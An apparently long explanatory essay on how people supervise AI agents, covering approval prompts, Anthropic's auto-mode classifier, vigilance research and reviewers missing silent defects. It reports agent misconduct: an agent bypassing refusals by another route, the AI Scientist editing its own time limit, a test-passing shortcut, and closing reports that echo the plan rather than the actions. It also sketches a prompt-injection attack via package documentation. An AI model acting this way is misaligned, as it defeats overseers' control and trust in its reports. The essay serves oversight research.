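Approval fatigue would produce such a decline. But Anthropic doesn't give the share of harmless commands that the testers refused, so it isn't clear whether they stopped recognising danger or just became more willing to approve any command. The testers also had none of their own files at risk. Ziadeh and Knoche's survey suggests that automation bias is strongest among people without a stake in the task, so developers protecting their own work might do better.

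Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed another 115. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered the questions about permissions, about 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and many also relied on interrupting the agent. One interviewee complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the purpose of working faster. These are all self-reports, and the pilots' questionnaire is a reason to treat them cautiously.

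In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, and the rest described demonstrated attacks or weaknesses. Failures of user review contributed to the problem in 105 reports. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the approval prompt did not make clear what the action would do. Some reports involved both problems.

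So in most of the 105 cases nobody was reading prompts, which makes them failures of delegation as much as of attention. But even a careful reader might have approved the 31 uninformative prompts. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever that file contains. Since people publish reports only when something has gone wrong, the collection can't show how much harm approval requests have prevented.

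### Replacing most prompts with a classifier

In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode, an AI classifier checks each action in place of the user, sorting it as safe or risky. It blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. Claude then tries a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

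The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with testers, and its performance did not decline during long sessions. It stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only 6 that it had allowed. Adding the testers' checks to the classifier's would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to only 89.6%.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users were not randomly assigned to the two modes and may have been doing different work. The results also depend on an AI model's grading of the harm.

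Anthropic sells Claude Code and has a commercial interest in customers letting it work for longer without interruption. The company reports that, among its business customers, auto mode users complete about 25% more code changes. It does not report the share of harmless commands that the classifier blocked in the experiment, which a buyer would want to know because a classifier that blocked every command would also have caught all the dangerous ones.

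In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about Anthropic's article, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps doesn't make agents safe, and that auto mode is an improvement. But Willison points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and worries more about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. For example, a software package's documentation could tell the agent to run a second package before testing, and that second package could steal data. The command would look like ordinary preparation, and Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could stop it.

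In response to concerns about prompt injection, Anthropic cites a test it commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which tried 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Willison would like more independent confirmation. The test is also better evidence about the models than about the classifier, since Anthropic's latest models resisted all but 0.09% of the attacks even with permission checks switched off.

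Neither Anthropic nor Willison defends approving every action by hand. Anthropic relies on a classifier to judge actions more consistently, whereas Willison would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. Willison's approach seems safer against the worst outcomes, because it still works if the classifier and the supervisor both make a mistake. But somebody eventually has to put the billing repair into the live system, and limiting the agent's access doesn't determine whether doing so is safe. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems personally.

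### Judging consequences and reversibility

To judge a request, the supervisor has to work out what the action would change, whether the task calls for it, and whether anyone could undo it. The wording of a command is often a poor guide. In one of Anthropic's cases, an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full control of the cloud account. The role might have been appropriate for another task, and only comparing it with the original request showed that it was wrong for this one.

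Practitioners already use some of these cues. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77% checked more carefully when a request was to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% did so when a request was unexpected. Interviewees also considered whether they could recover from a mistake. Deleting a file does little harm if there is a backup, but can be a disaster without one. Of the harmful cases with a known outcome that Zhong and colleagues collected, 31% were easy to reverse and 40% caused some permanent loss. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and erased the user's home directory instead, because "~" is also shorthand for that directory.

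People may be too willing to let agents read files. In the survey, 98% of respondents were more willing to grant read-only access. Reading doesn't change the files, but an agent that has read a password may leak it, and restoring a backup can't undo the leak. Leaked secrets accounted for 17% of the harmful operations that Zhong and colleagues recorded. Still, 62% of the practitioners would never let an agent see sensitive data, though it is hard to know which files contain it.

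An approval request sometimes leaves out facts the supervisor needs to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent later asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are permitted, but several steps earlier the agent copied raw invoice data into the file.

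They tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, who made 12 decisions each. Half the requests were unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
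| The same facts, arranged to show the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

People given the last version were better at telling dangerous requests from safe ones, not just more suspicious. Their sensitivity (d′) works out at about 1.8, compared with 1.3 for people given the short description. Most of the gain came from having more information, and the further benefit of rearranging it could be chance. The two fullest versions did equally badly when the danger depended on a chain of several steps, and people approved 7 of 30 such requests with each. A supervisor who sees only a bare request to send a file should therefore find out what went into the file, which may mean opening the trace.

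Better prompts won't cure approval fatigue by themselves, so supervisors also need fewer requests. People who saw the best version of the prompt still refused 14% of the safe requests. If only 1 request in 500 were harmful, about 1 refusal in 94 would be correct, which is worse than in the earlier example.

### Choosing what to be asked about

Suppose rules or a classifier handle most of the 5,000 requests in the earlier example, allowing 95% of the harmless ones and, by mistake, one of the ten harmful ones. The supervisor now sees about 260 requests, nine of them harmful. If they refuse the same proportions of harmful and harmless requests as before, they will stop five harmful actions instead of six, but three in ten of their refusals will be right instead of one in 43. If having fewer requests helps them catch 80% of the harmful ones, they will stop seven, more than when they saw everything.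 This may be optimistic, since the remaining requests would probably be the hardest to judge.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, reaches a similar conclusion by simulation. The fewest dangerous actions got through when the reviewer saw 64% to 72% of requests, depending on how many the reviewer could handle before tiring. Turan acknowledges that this result follows from assuming that a reviewer becomes less reliable after a set number of requests, and that the fatigue curve isn't based on data from real reviewers.

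Choosing which requests need a person's approval also requires agreement on what counts as risky. Turan had three language models, playing cautious, pragmatic and rule-bound reviewers, label 125 agent actions, many of them deliberately chosen to be difficult. Their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.52 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). One reviewer called 87 of the actions safe and another only 45. Because the reviewers were models and many of the cases were hard, these results are weak evidence of how often human supervisors would disagree. They do illustrate how reviewers with different risk tolerances can judge the same command differently, and an employer with several supervisors on one payment system would do well to set one risk tolerance for all of them.

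Writing the rules in advance is hard. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. The policies people wrote beforehand blocked less overreach than either approving each action or leaving the decisions to an automated reviewer. When people could set standing rules, they set most of them to "ask", which postponed the decision until the agent was running, and then they approved most of the overreach.

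Useful rules allow many actions and forbid some outright, so that the agent has to ask only about actions that are consequential and depend on the circumstances. The permissions in the billing brief already follow this pattern, though the agent should also have to ask before sending anything outside the company. The supervisor might then get five requests in an afternoon and have time to investigate each one.

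The scope of each approval or refusal also matters. One prompt that Zhong and colleagues reproduce lets the user approve a small edit to one file and also choose not to be asked again about `sed -i`, a command that can change any file the agent can reach. Refusals can be too narrow. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued by another route, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether that route respected the refusals. A supervisor who objects to an outcome should therefore rule out the outcome, for example by telling the agent to do nothing that requires a customer's password, instead of refusing only the command that would open the password file.

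Making an agent's actions reversible can remove the need for many approval requests. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that holds an agent's changes separately until the user accepts them. During the run, it asks only about sensitive access. The supervisor can then judge what the commands did to the files, which is easier than predicting their effects from their wording. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less. A payment or an email still needs approval beforehand, because YoloFS can't undo either.

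## Watching an agent while it works

An agent that asks for fewer approvals works for longer stretches on its own. Its supervisor can spend that time following the trace, ready to interrupt. Psychologists have studied this kind of watching since the 1940s and have found that people do it badly even when what they need to notice is simple. It is less clear how much of this applies to supervising agents, because following a trace requires understanding text and many supervisors don't stay to watch.

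### Mackworth's clock

In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth wanted to know how long airborne radar operators could keep watch before their performance suffered. Shalev describes the test in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. A six-inch pointer moved around a blank white surface in equal steps, one per second. The person watching had to report each time the pointer skipped a step, which happened 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in every hundred steps.

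Some people watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours separated by a half-hour break. Those who watched without a break missed many more skips after the first half hour, and their performance stayed low until the end. Those who had a break recovered fully. In another version, people watched for two hours while waiting for a telephone message. Waiting made them perform worse overall, but they improved sharply when they were urged by telephone to try harder.

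People detect fewer rare signals the longer they watch, an effect called the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, includes results from three laboratories whose tests had about 30 signals an hour. Even at the start, people missed between 15% and 33% of the signals, and by the end they missed roughly 10 to 20 percentage points more.

### Why detection falls

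One explanation is that watching is hard work and uses up a limited supply of attention. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, call this resource depletion theory. It predicts that sensitivity (d′) will fall the longer someone watches.

Other explanations focus on the monotony of the job. Welford's 1981 theory, described in a MITRE review of vigilance research, attributes the vigilance decrement to falling arousal. A more recent theory holds that people keep the same capacity for attention but let it drift to unrelated thoughts. During such a lapse, the observer's skill at recognising signals makes no difference.

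A third possibility is that people become less willing to report what they see. In 1978, Craig analysed 30 published studies and argued that observers begin by expecting too many signals. As they learn how rare signals are, they raise their threshold for reporting one, so both false alarms and hits fall.

According to *The vigilance decrement*, a 1995 analysis by See and colleagues found that sensitivity, the ability to tell signals from noise, fell in the vast majority of 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies. But Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued in *A Critical Examination of the Evidence for Sensitivity Loss in Modern Vigilance Tasks* (2016) that a shift in criterion, or how readily people report a signal, can look like a loss of sensitivity when false alarms are very rare.

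Suppose an observer reports 90% of the signals and 1% of the other items, which gives a d′ of 3.6. If the observer then becomes more cautious but is just as good at telling the two apart, the hit rate might fall to 80% and the false alarm rate to about 0.3%. If each block of the test has only 90 non-signals, the observer will make about one false alarm in an early block and usually none in a late one. These counts are too small to show how far the false alarm rate has fallen. The hit rate visibly drops while the false alarm rate barely seems to move, so the calculated d′ falls even though the true d′ hasn't changed.

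Thomson and colleagues tested this by having people watch a stream of words and respond to any four-legged animal. For one group, all the other words were everyday objects, such as "phone". For another group, some of the other words were animals without four legs, such as "lobster", and these drew enough false alarms to measure. Sensitivity seemed to fall when the researchers compared the four-legged animals with all the other words, but when they compared them only with the other animals, sensitivity held steady and the criterion shifted.

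Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues replied in *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings* (2017) that the critique misinterpreted earlier research. In *Can Vigilance Tasks Be Administered Online?* (2018), Claypoole, Neigel and colleagues repeated the word test with 130 students in a laboratory. Detection fell over about 12 minutes. The results matched the original on some measures, including the corrected ones that Thomson and colleagues had proposed, but not on the traditional ones. This doesn't settle much, since the dispute is about whether the traditional measures can be trusted.

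A better approach is to vary the strength of the signal and plot how often people report it at each strength. A change of criterion moves the curve sideways, a loss of sensitivity makes it less steep, and lapses lower its top, because an inattentive person misses even obvious signals. *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* used this method with 356 people, who watched for pairs of small marks that were unusually far apart. Over time they became more reluctant to report a signal and had more lapses, but the data gave decisive evidence against a loss of sensitivity. A reanalysis also attributed an earlier finding of lost sensitivity to a badly specified model.

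Recent evidence on why monitoring gets worse over time favours lapses in attention and shifts in criterion (how readily a person raises an alarm) over depleted attention, although *The vigilance decrement* suggests that no single explanation is likely to fit every case. If the recent evidence is right, supervisors may still be able to recognise a fault late in the day but become less attentive and less ready to raise an alarm. Breaks are a sensible precaution under any of these explanations.

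### Steady reliability and rare faults

Supervisors watch systems that usually work correctly, and a system's record affects how closely they watch it. *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) describes an experiment in which people steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel by hand while an automated system dealt with engine malfunctions. The system sometimes missed a malfunction, which the person was supposed to catch. People caught about 33% of these failures when the system's reliability stayed constant, and about 82% when it alternated between high and low.

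People who only had to monitor the engines caught nearly all the failures, however steady the automation was. The problem therefore seems to arise when other work competes for a person's attention and the automation gives them no reason to look, as when a supervisor answers email while an agent runs. A long run of good results is a poor reason to stop checking. Passi and Singh (2026) likewise warn in *The Oversight Fallacy* that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people become complacent.

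People are more likely to miss faults when faults are rare, even if they are actively looking. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, a task resembling baggage screening. People missed about 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but about 30% when only one in a hundred did.

An older experiment, described in *The vigilance decrement*, suggests why. Baddeley and Colquhoun (1969) showed people rows of six discs and asked them to report any row in which one disc was slightly larger. The share of rows with a larger disc ranged from 2% to 36%. When larger discs were rarer, people reported a smaller share of them but also made fewer false alarms, as they would if they had become more reluctant to respond. The same pressure makes people approve nearly every request, and a supervisor of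 a good agent faces it all day, whether or not the agent asks for anything.

### The Uber test car

In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the car made a mistake. In 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board reported that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path.

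The operator had looked at a phone on and off throughout the trip, and looked up only about a second before the crash. The Board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least reduce the force of the impact. It called the distraction a typical effect of complacency about automation.

The Board also criticised Uber for rarely checking how its operators behaved, although it had the means to do so. Uber had earlier reduced the crew of each car from two people to one, leaving nobody to notice when the operator stopped watching. This fits Sterz and colleagues' point that self-control depends on the job as well as the person.

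Mackworth's observers missed some of the skips while still trying to watch, whereas the operator had stopped looking at the road, so being better at recognising hazards would not have helped. To prevent this kind of failure, an employer has to find out whether its supervisors are watching at all, and can't infer that they are from months without an accident.

### From clocks to traces

A supervisor reading a trace has more time to catch a mistake than one watching a pointer. A skipped step passes in a second, but a suspicious command stays in the trace, so the supervisor can scroll back to it or pause the agent while they think. Mistakes in a trace are harder to recognize, though, because they don't look wrong the way a skipped step does. The supervisor has to understand what the agent was trying to do to see that a command is a mistake.

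Gyles and colleagues tested a task a little closer to this, asking people to imagine monitoring a computer network for malicious activity. Every 1.5 seconds, four three-digit numbers appeared, and participants had to judge whether their average was below 500 (normal) or above 500 (malicious). One display in five was malicious. Among the 180 people whose results were analysed, the share of malicious displays they caught barely changed over 12 minutes. Lapses rose from about 5% of displays to 7%, but people also became slightly better at judging the numbers, which partly offset the lapses.

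This is only partly reassuring, because malicious displays were far more common than faults would be in a good agent's work. Gyles and colleagues point to another experiment with numbers, in which at most 2% of displays were signals and the hit rate fell by about 35 percentage points between the first six minutes and the next six. The two tasks differed in other ways, so the rarity of signals may not explain the whole gap. Still, the result shows that performance can fall sharply over time even when a task depends on understanding.

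Neither experiment involved reading connected text, but a trace can contain a lot of it. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five agents had to find which two birthplaces of US presidents lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. A supervisor following such a run live would have to skim, and would then miss faults even if they weren't tired.

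### When nobody is watching

Many supervisors do something else while the agent runs. The developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues rarely monitored their agents. Suppliers present not having to watch as a benefit. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the problem with approving every action is that users can't start a large task and walk away.

For a supervisor who only looks in on an agent from time to time, how often they check matters much more than the vigilance decrement, the decline in attention during long periods of monitoring. If they check every 20 minutes and a fault can begin at any time, it will run for an average of ten minutes before they have a chance to see it. That may be fine for a prototype with no access to anything important, but it is far too long for an agent that can email customers. The interval should depend on how much damage the agent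 could do between checks. For some tasks no interval is short enough, so the supervisor has to limit the agent's access instead.

A supervisor can also rely on the agent to stop and ask for input. In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping (35%) was to offer a choice between approaches. These pauses are useful, but an agent can't ask about a mistake it hasn't recognised, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

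### What experienced users do

The same study shows how people's supervision changes with practice. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full auto-approval, meaning without approving any actions by hand, in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions also increased, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced ones. (A turn is a stretch of work that ends when Claude finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.)

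Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If so, experienced users supervise at least as actively as before, and perhaps focus their attention where it is more useful.

The figures would look much the same if users had simply come to trust the agent more. Someone who stops approving each action individually can no longer object by refusing at a prompt and has to interrupt the agent instead. Interruptions could then rise even while total objections fell. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that Claude Code's default settings push new users towards approving each action.

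The experienced users may also have differed from newer users from the start. The study of auto-approval covered only people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so a user had to average about five sessions a day to reach 750. Many people who tried Claude Code and found it unreliable would never have used it that much.

Users' reasons for interrupting help somewhat, though Claude itself classified them. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others had little to do with faults, such as the 7% from users who already had enough help to continue by themselves. If the same shares hold for experienced users, they correct Claude or give it missing context in roughly 3% of turns. They would then be catching most of its errors if Claude went wrong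 in 4% of turns, but worryingly few if it went wrong in 20%.

Anthropic doesn't report how many errors users missed, so its data can't show whether experienced users supervise better. I suspect both explanations are partly true. To separate them, a researcher could plant the same faults in an agent's work while new and experienced users supervise it, then compare how many each group stopped in time.

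### Knowing what normal progress looks like

To interrupt an agent at the right moment, a supervisor has to know what the work looks like when it is going well. Passi and Singh studied this in a computational biology laboratory, where scientists test how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, perform ordinary research tasks. The scientists run the agents on set tasks and examine the results and traces afterwards instead of watching continuously, but some of their checks would also work during a run.

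In one task, the agent had to use the tracked movements of a walking fly to label each moment by whether a leg was on the ground or swinging. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, began with a simple plot of the positions of the left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates its legs, so one line should rise as the other falls. If the lines don't alternate, something has already gone wrong, and there is no point in letting the agent build on it.

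Ryo could make this check in seconds, without reading the agent's reasoning or code, but only because he knew how flies walk. A supervisor without that knowledge might learn nothing from the same plot. Before starting the agent, someone new to a field might therefore do well to ask an expert what a sound intermediate result looks like.

Even a good check can miss errors. The agent sometimes moved data between the programming languages Python, which counts from zero, and MATLAB, which counts from one. If it didn't allow for the difference, every label shifted by one video frame. The program still ran without errors and the leg plot looked right, so someone would have to compare a few labels with the original video to catch the mistake.

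In another task, the agent had to measure how fast a group of flies moved with a light on and with it off. It used one fly to represent the group instead of calculating an average for each fly and then averaging across them. That fly happened to be close to the group average, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The team found the shortcut only by examining how the agent had reached its answer. A supervisor who knew the proper method could have noticed during the run that the agent had not calculated an average for each fly.

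Passi and Singh use "steering" for the guidance and limits a supervisor sets before a run. The laboratory team disagreed about how much guidance to give. A minimal prompt contained little more than the goal, the data and the desired output, while a maximal one also gave intermediate steps and helper code. In one small trial, the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt, but the maximal one cost more to run. The team also worried that a very detailed prompt would do the scientific thinking for the agent and make the test meaningless. An ordinary supervisor needn't worry about that, and can compare the agent's progress with the steps in the prompt.

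For the billing repair, an agent making normal progress might start by finding the code that retries payments and writing a test that reproduces the double charge. The test should fail before the repair and pass afterwards. If it passes before the repair, it isn't testing the fault. Like the leg plot, this check takes seconds and can save the supervisor from reading a long trace, though it can't show whether the test covers every way a customer might be charged twice.

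A supervisor who notices a problem doesn't always need to interrupt at once. Dhanorkar and colleagues' participants found that correcting an agent midway often failed, and an unnecessary interruption wastes work. An awkwardly named variable can wait for the final review. But if the agent has wrongly assumed that the payment provider recognises repeated reference numbers, the supervisor should stop it immediately, because everything it does next will depend on that assumption.

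The supervisor should also step in when an agent starts to change its own limits. Passi and Singh describe how the AI Scientist, a research system built by Sakana AI, ran experiments that exceeded their time limit. It tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. If the billing agent tried to extend its 40-minute limit in the same way, a supervisor who waited for it to finish might wait a long time.

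## Reviewing finished work and the record of how it was done

When an agent finishes, its supervisor can examine the work, the agent's closing report and the trace. Even without the pressure of a live run, reviewers miss many silent defects, which are errors that no failed test or warning reveals.

### Silent defects in short programming tasks

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people, most of whom rated themselves intermediate programmers, complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. For each task, participants read the requirements and asked the agent to write a function. They could then read the code, change it, run it on their own examples or question the agent. They couldn't hand in the work until it passed automatic checks, and the researchers warned them in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functionality.

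The researchers controlled what the agent first wrote. In two tasks its code was correct. In two others it failed the checks, and a comment explained what was wrong. In the remaining two the code had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the checks but broke one of the requirements. Participants did one task of each kind, learned how their three solutions had fared, and then did three more.

Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result, or 39%. The share rose from 27.8% in the first round to 51.4% in the second. One participant who failed a task in the first round suspected a trap and checked more thoroughly after that. The first-round figure is probably closer to ordinary work, where a reviewer may not hear about a missed defect for months.

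More skilled programmers resolved more of their silent defects. The six beginners resolved 16.7%, the 23 intermediate programmers 39.1% and the seven advanced programmers 57.1%. Experience with AI agents had no detectable relationship with success. The beginner and advanced groups are too small for their exact percentages to mean much, but an employer choosing reviewers would do better to look for people who could have done the task themselves than for heavy users of agents.

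Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained (79%), they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Seeing their first-round results didn't noticeably make their confidence a better guide.

Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful, at least when compared with their own usual ratings. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the one they caught. But they gave these ratings after finishing the task, so finding the defect may have made them feel more thorough.

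Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. They must have spent some of the extra time repairing the defect, so this doesn't show that slower reviewers catch more. In tasks where they resolved the defect, they spent 62% of the time not typing, compared with 43% in the others, perhaps because they were reading or thinking, so constant typing isn't a good sign. Eye movements and heart rate didn't reliably distinguish good reviews from bad ones.

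A visible failure seemed to make people more careful for a short time. When the silent defect came in the next task, they resolved 12 of 24 (50%), but when a task with correct code came in between, they resolved only 1 of 11 (9.1%). The second figure comes from just six people. Overall, participants resolved roughly 40% of silent defects both before and after a visible failure. The fading is therefore only a plausible lead, though it fits the older finding that people check less when automation has been working steadily. Supervisors shouldn't count on an earlier failure to keep them alert.

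### Where the reviews broke down

Dissanayake and colleagues traced what people did in each task with a silent defect. In 65 of the 71 tasks they did something beyond the compulsory checks, so skipping the review altogether explains few of the failures. The 43 failures divide as follows:

| How the review ended | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory checks | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in a general way | 23 |
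| Tested a specific risk, but not the relevant one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |

The 23 general reviews included rerunning the example supplied with the task and asking the agent to check its code without telling it what to look for. These actions feel like checking, and an activity log would record them as checks, but they were unlikely to expose the defect.

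One of the tasks shows why. The agent had to write a function that adds up what each member of a gym owes. An approved charge counts towards the total, a refund reduces it, and a cancelled charge makes no difference. The defective code treated refunds like cancellations and ignored them. With some made-up amounts, three possible tests would give these results:

| Test | Correct total | Total from the defective code |
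|---|---|---|
| $40 approved | $40 | $40 |
| $40 approved, $25 cancelled | $40 | $40 |
| $40 approved, $40 refunded | $0 | $40 |

The second test is a sensible check of a real requirement, but the defective code passes it. Only the third test reveals the fault, and the reviewer still has to notice that $40 is wrong. That is easier for someone who worked out the right answer before running the test.

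This was the easiest of the six defects, and 9 of the 12 people who faced it fixed it. The hardest was in a function that merges overlapping classes in the same room. The code also merged back-to-back classes, such as one ending at 10:00 and another starting at 10:00, because it used "less than or equal to" where it needed "less than". Only 1 of 12 people caught this. The 12 spent longer on the task on average (8.7 minutes against 6.1), and their average confidence was still above 4 out of 5. The catch rate of 39% could therefore be very different for another six defects.

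People fixed the defect in 26 of the 35 tasks where they had produced evidence that could reveal it, and in two of the other 36. Better programmers were probably more likely to think of the right test, so the study doesn't prove that telling people to look for such evidence would help them as much.

The second round offers a little more support. People went beyond the compulsory checks about as often as before (in 91% of tasks), but they recognised the defect in 54% of tasks, up from 31%. They seem to have aimed their checks better and understood them better, although the rise in targeted checks alone could be due to chance. The study doesn't report a false alarm rate, so some of the improvement might have come from people suspecting everything.

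### Three studies of how to display a trace

Reviewing an agent that has visited twenty web pages and returned one number is harder than rerunning a short function, because the reviewer has to work out where the number came from. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this problem, conducted at Microsoft with Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm, and eight people took part in both the first and second studies.

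In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could follow a trace made up of text, summaries and screenshots. The completed work was wrong in 1 of 9 attempts at ordering a pizza, 5 of 10 at listing tuna recipes and 10 of 12 at working out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them arrived at the correct answer. Only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affected the price.

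The trace contained much of what participants needed, but they found it long and repetitive. It could also be wrong. In the failed pizza order, the agent logged three items going into the cart although the browser showed two, and the participant believed the log.

For the second study, the researchers wrote three kinds of summary by hand. One was a flowchart that showed the agent's steps in order. The second, a citation version, explained the answer in a paragraph with links to the supporting screenshots. The third, a specification, listed the requirements, whether the agent had met each one, and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants then judged whether finished answers were correct.

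| Summary | Correct judgements when the answer was wrong | Correct judgements when the answer was right | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The specification looks best, but the sample is small, with 39% and 65% corresponding to 9 and 15 of 23 judgements. Each summary was also used with a different set of tasks, so the specification may have had easier ones. Participants found the specification disconnected from the process and went back to the original trace more often than with the other summaries.

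The third study was a fairer test. Twelve new people judged answers both with a plain trace and with a new interface that combined the requirements and assumptions with links into the trace. Half the answers were wrong. The paper reports the results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

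When participants correctly rejected a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds on average with the new interface and 271 with the plain trace (g = −0.65). Across all answers, the new interface saved only about 12 seconds. Accuracy rose from 73% to 77% (g = 0.18), a difference of two judgements out of 48. The paper's averages imply that people rejected 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, and that both extra correct judgements came from accepting more of the right answers.

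Confidence changed more than time or accuracy. When people accepted a wrong answer, they rated their confidence at 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the plain trace (g = 0.85). The 95% confidence intervals for time and accuracy include zero, and the interval for confidence barely excludes it. Twelve participants are too few to establish how large any of these effects is. Still, users would probably tell a buyer that the new interface helped them, even though the number of errors they caught doesn't show that it did.

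Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks beside the requirements may have contributed to the false confidence. The researchers filled in the ticks from the agent's own trace, even where the trace was wrong. A reviewer could easily mistake a tick for an independent check, when it meant only that the agent had reported meeting the requirement.

### Why a reasonable process misleads

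In the second study, people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. One wrote that they could have followed a similar process themselves. Looking at the process also helped people find real errors, such as a step that never checked one of the criteria. But an agent can follow a good plan and still misread a price on one page, and a summary of the plan won't include that page.

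Evidence should reassure a reviewer less if it would often appear even when the work is wrong. Suppose an agent gets 20 of 100 answers wrong, and its process looks reasonable for 95% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. Of the 92 answers with a reasonable-looking process, 76 are right and 16 are wrong. That is an error rate of about 17%, only slightly lower than the 20% for all answers.

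By comparison, suppose the reviewer uses a direct test that 95% of right answers pass but only 20% of wrong ones do. Given 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, the reviewer will pass 76 right and 4 wrong, so only 5% of the passed answers are wrong. These figures are invented, but the comparison shows why a reviewer can read a trace carefully, find no problems and learn very little. Current agents write fluent plans whether or not they succeed, so their process is probably an even weaker signal than a human colleague's would be.

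The tests people chose had a similar weakness. Participants in the third study often checked the parts of a task where correctness would be obvious, such as the arithmetic, and missed an error somewhere else. For example, checking that the agent correctly multiplied the aquarium ticket price by four visits doesn't show whether it found the right price.

### Reports that don't match the work

Most developers read the agent's closing report before anything else, and some read little more. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared such reports with the logged actions in 5,851 real coding sessions. The typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims. On average, the report referred to about one action in eleven. A language model given only the report could reconstruct about a fifth of the log, even when it had to name only broad types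 of action, such as reading or writing a file.

A report has to omit some actions, or it would be as long as the log. More worryingly, the further the agent had departed from its stated plan, the more the order of actions implied by its report resembled that plan instead of what it had done. This measure compares only the order of broad types of action, and it doesn't show that the reported outcome was false. But a supervisor who approved a plan and then reads a report that matches it may wrongly conclude that the agent followed it.

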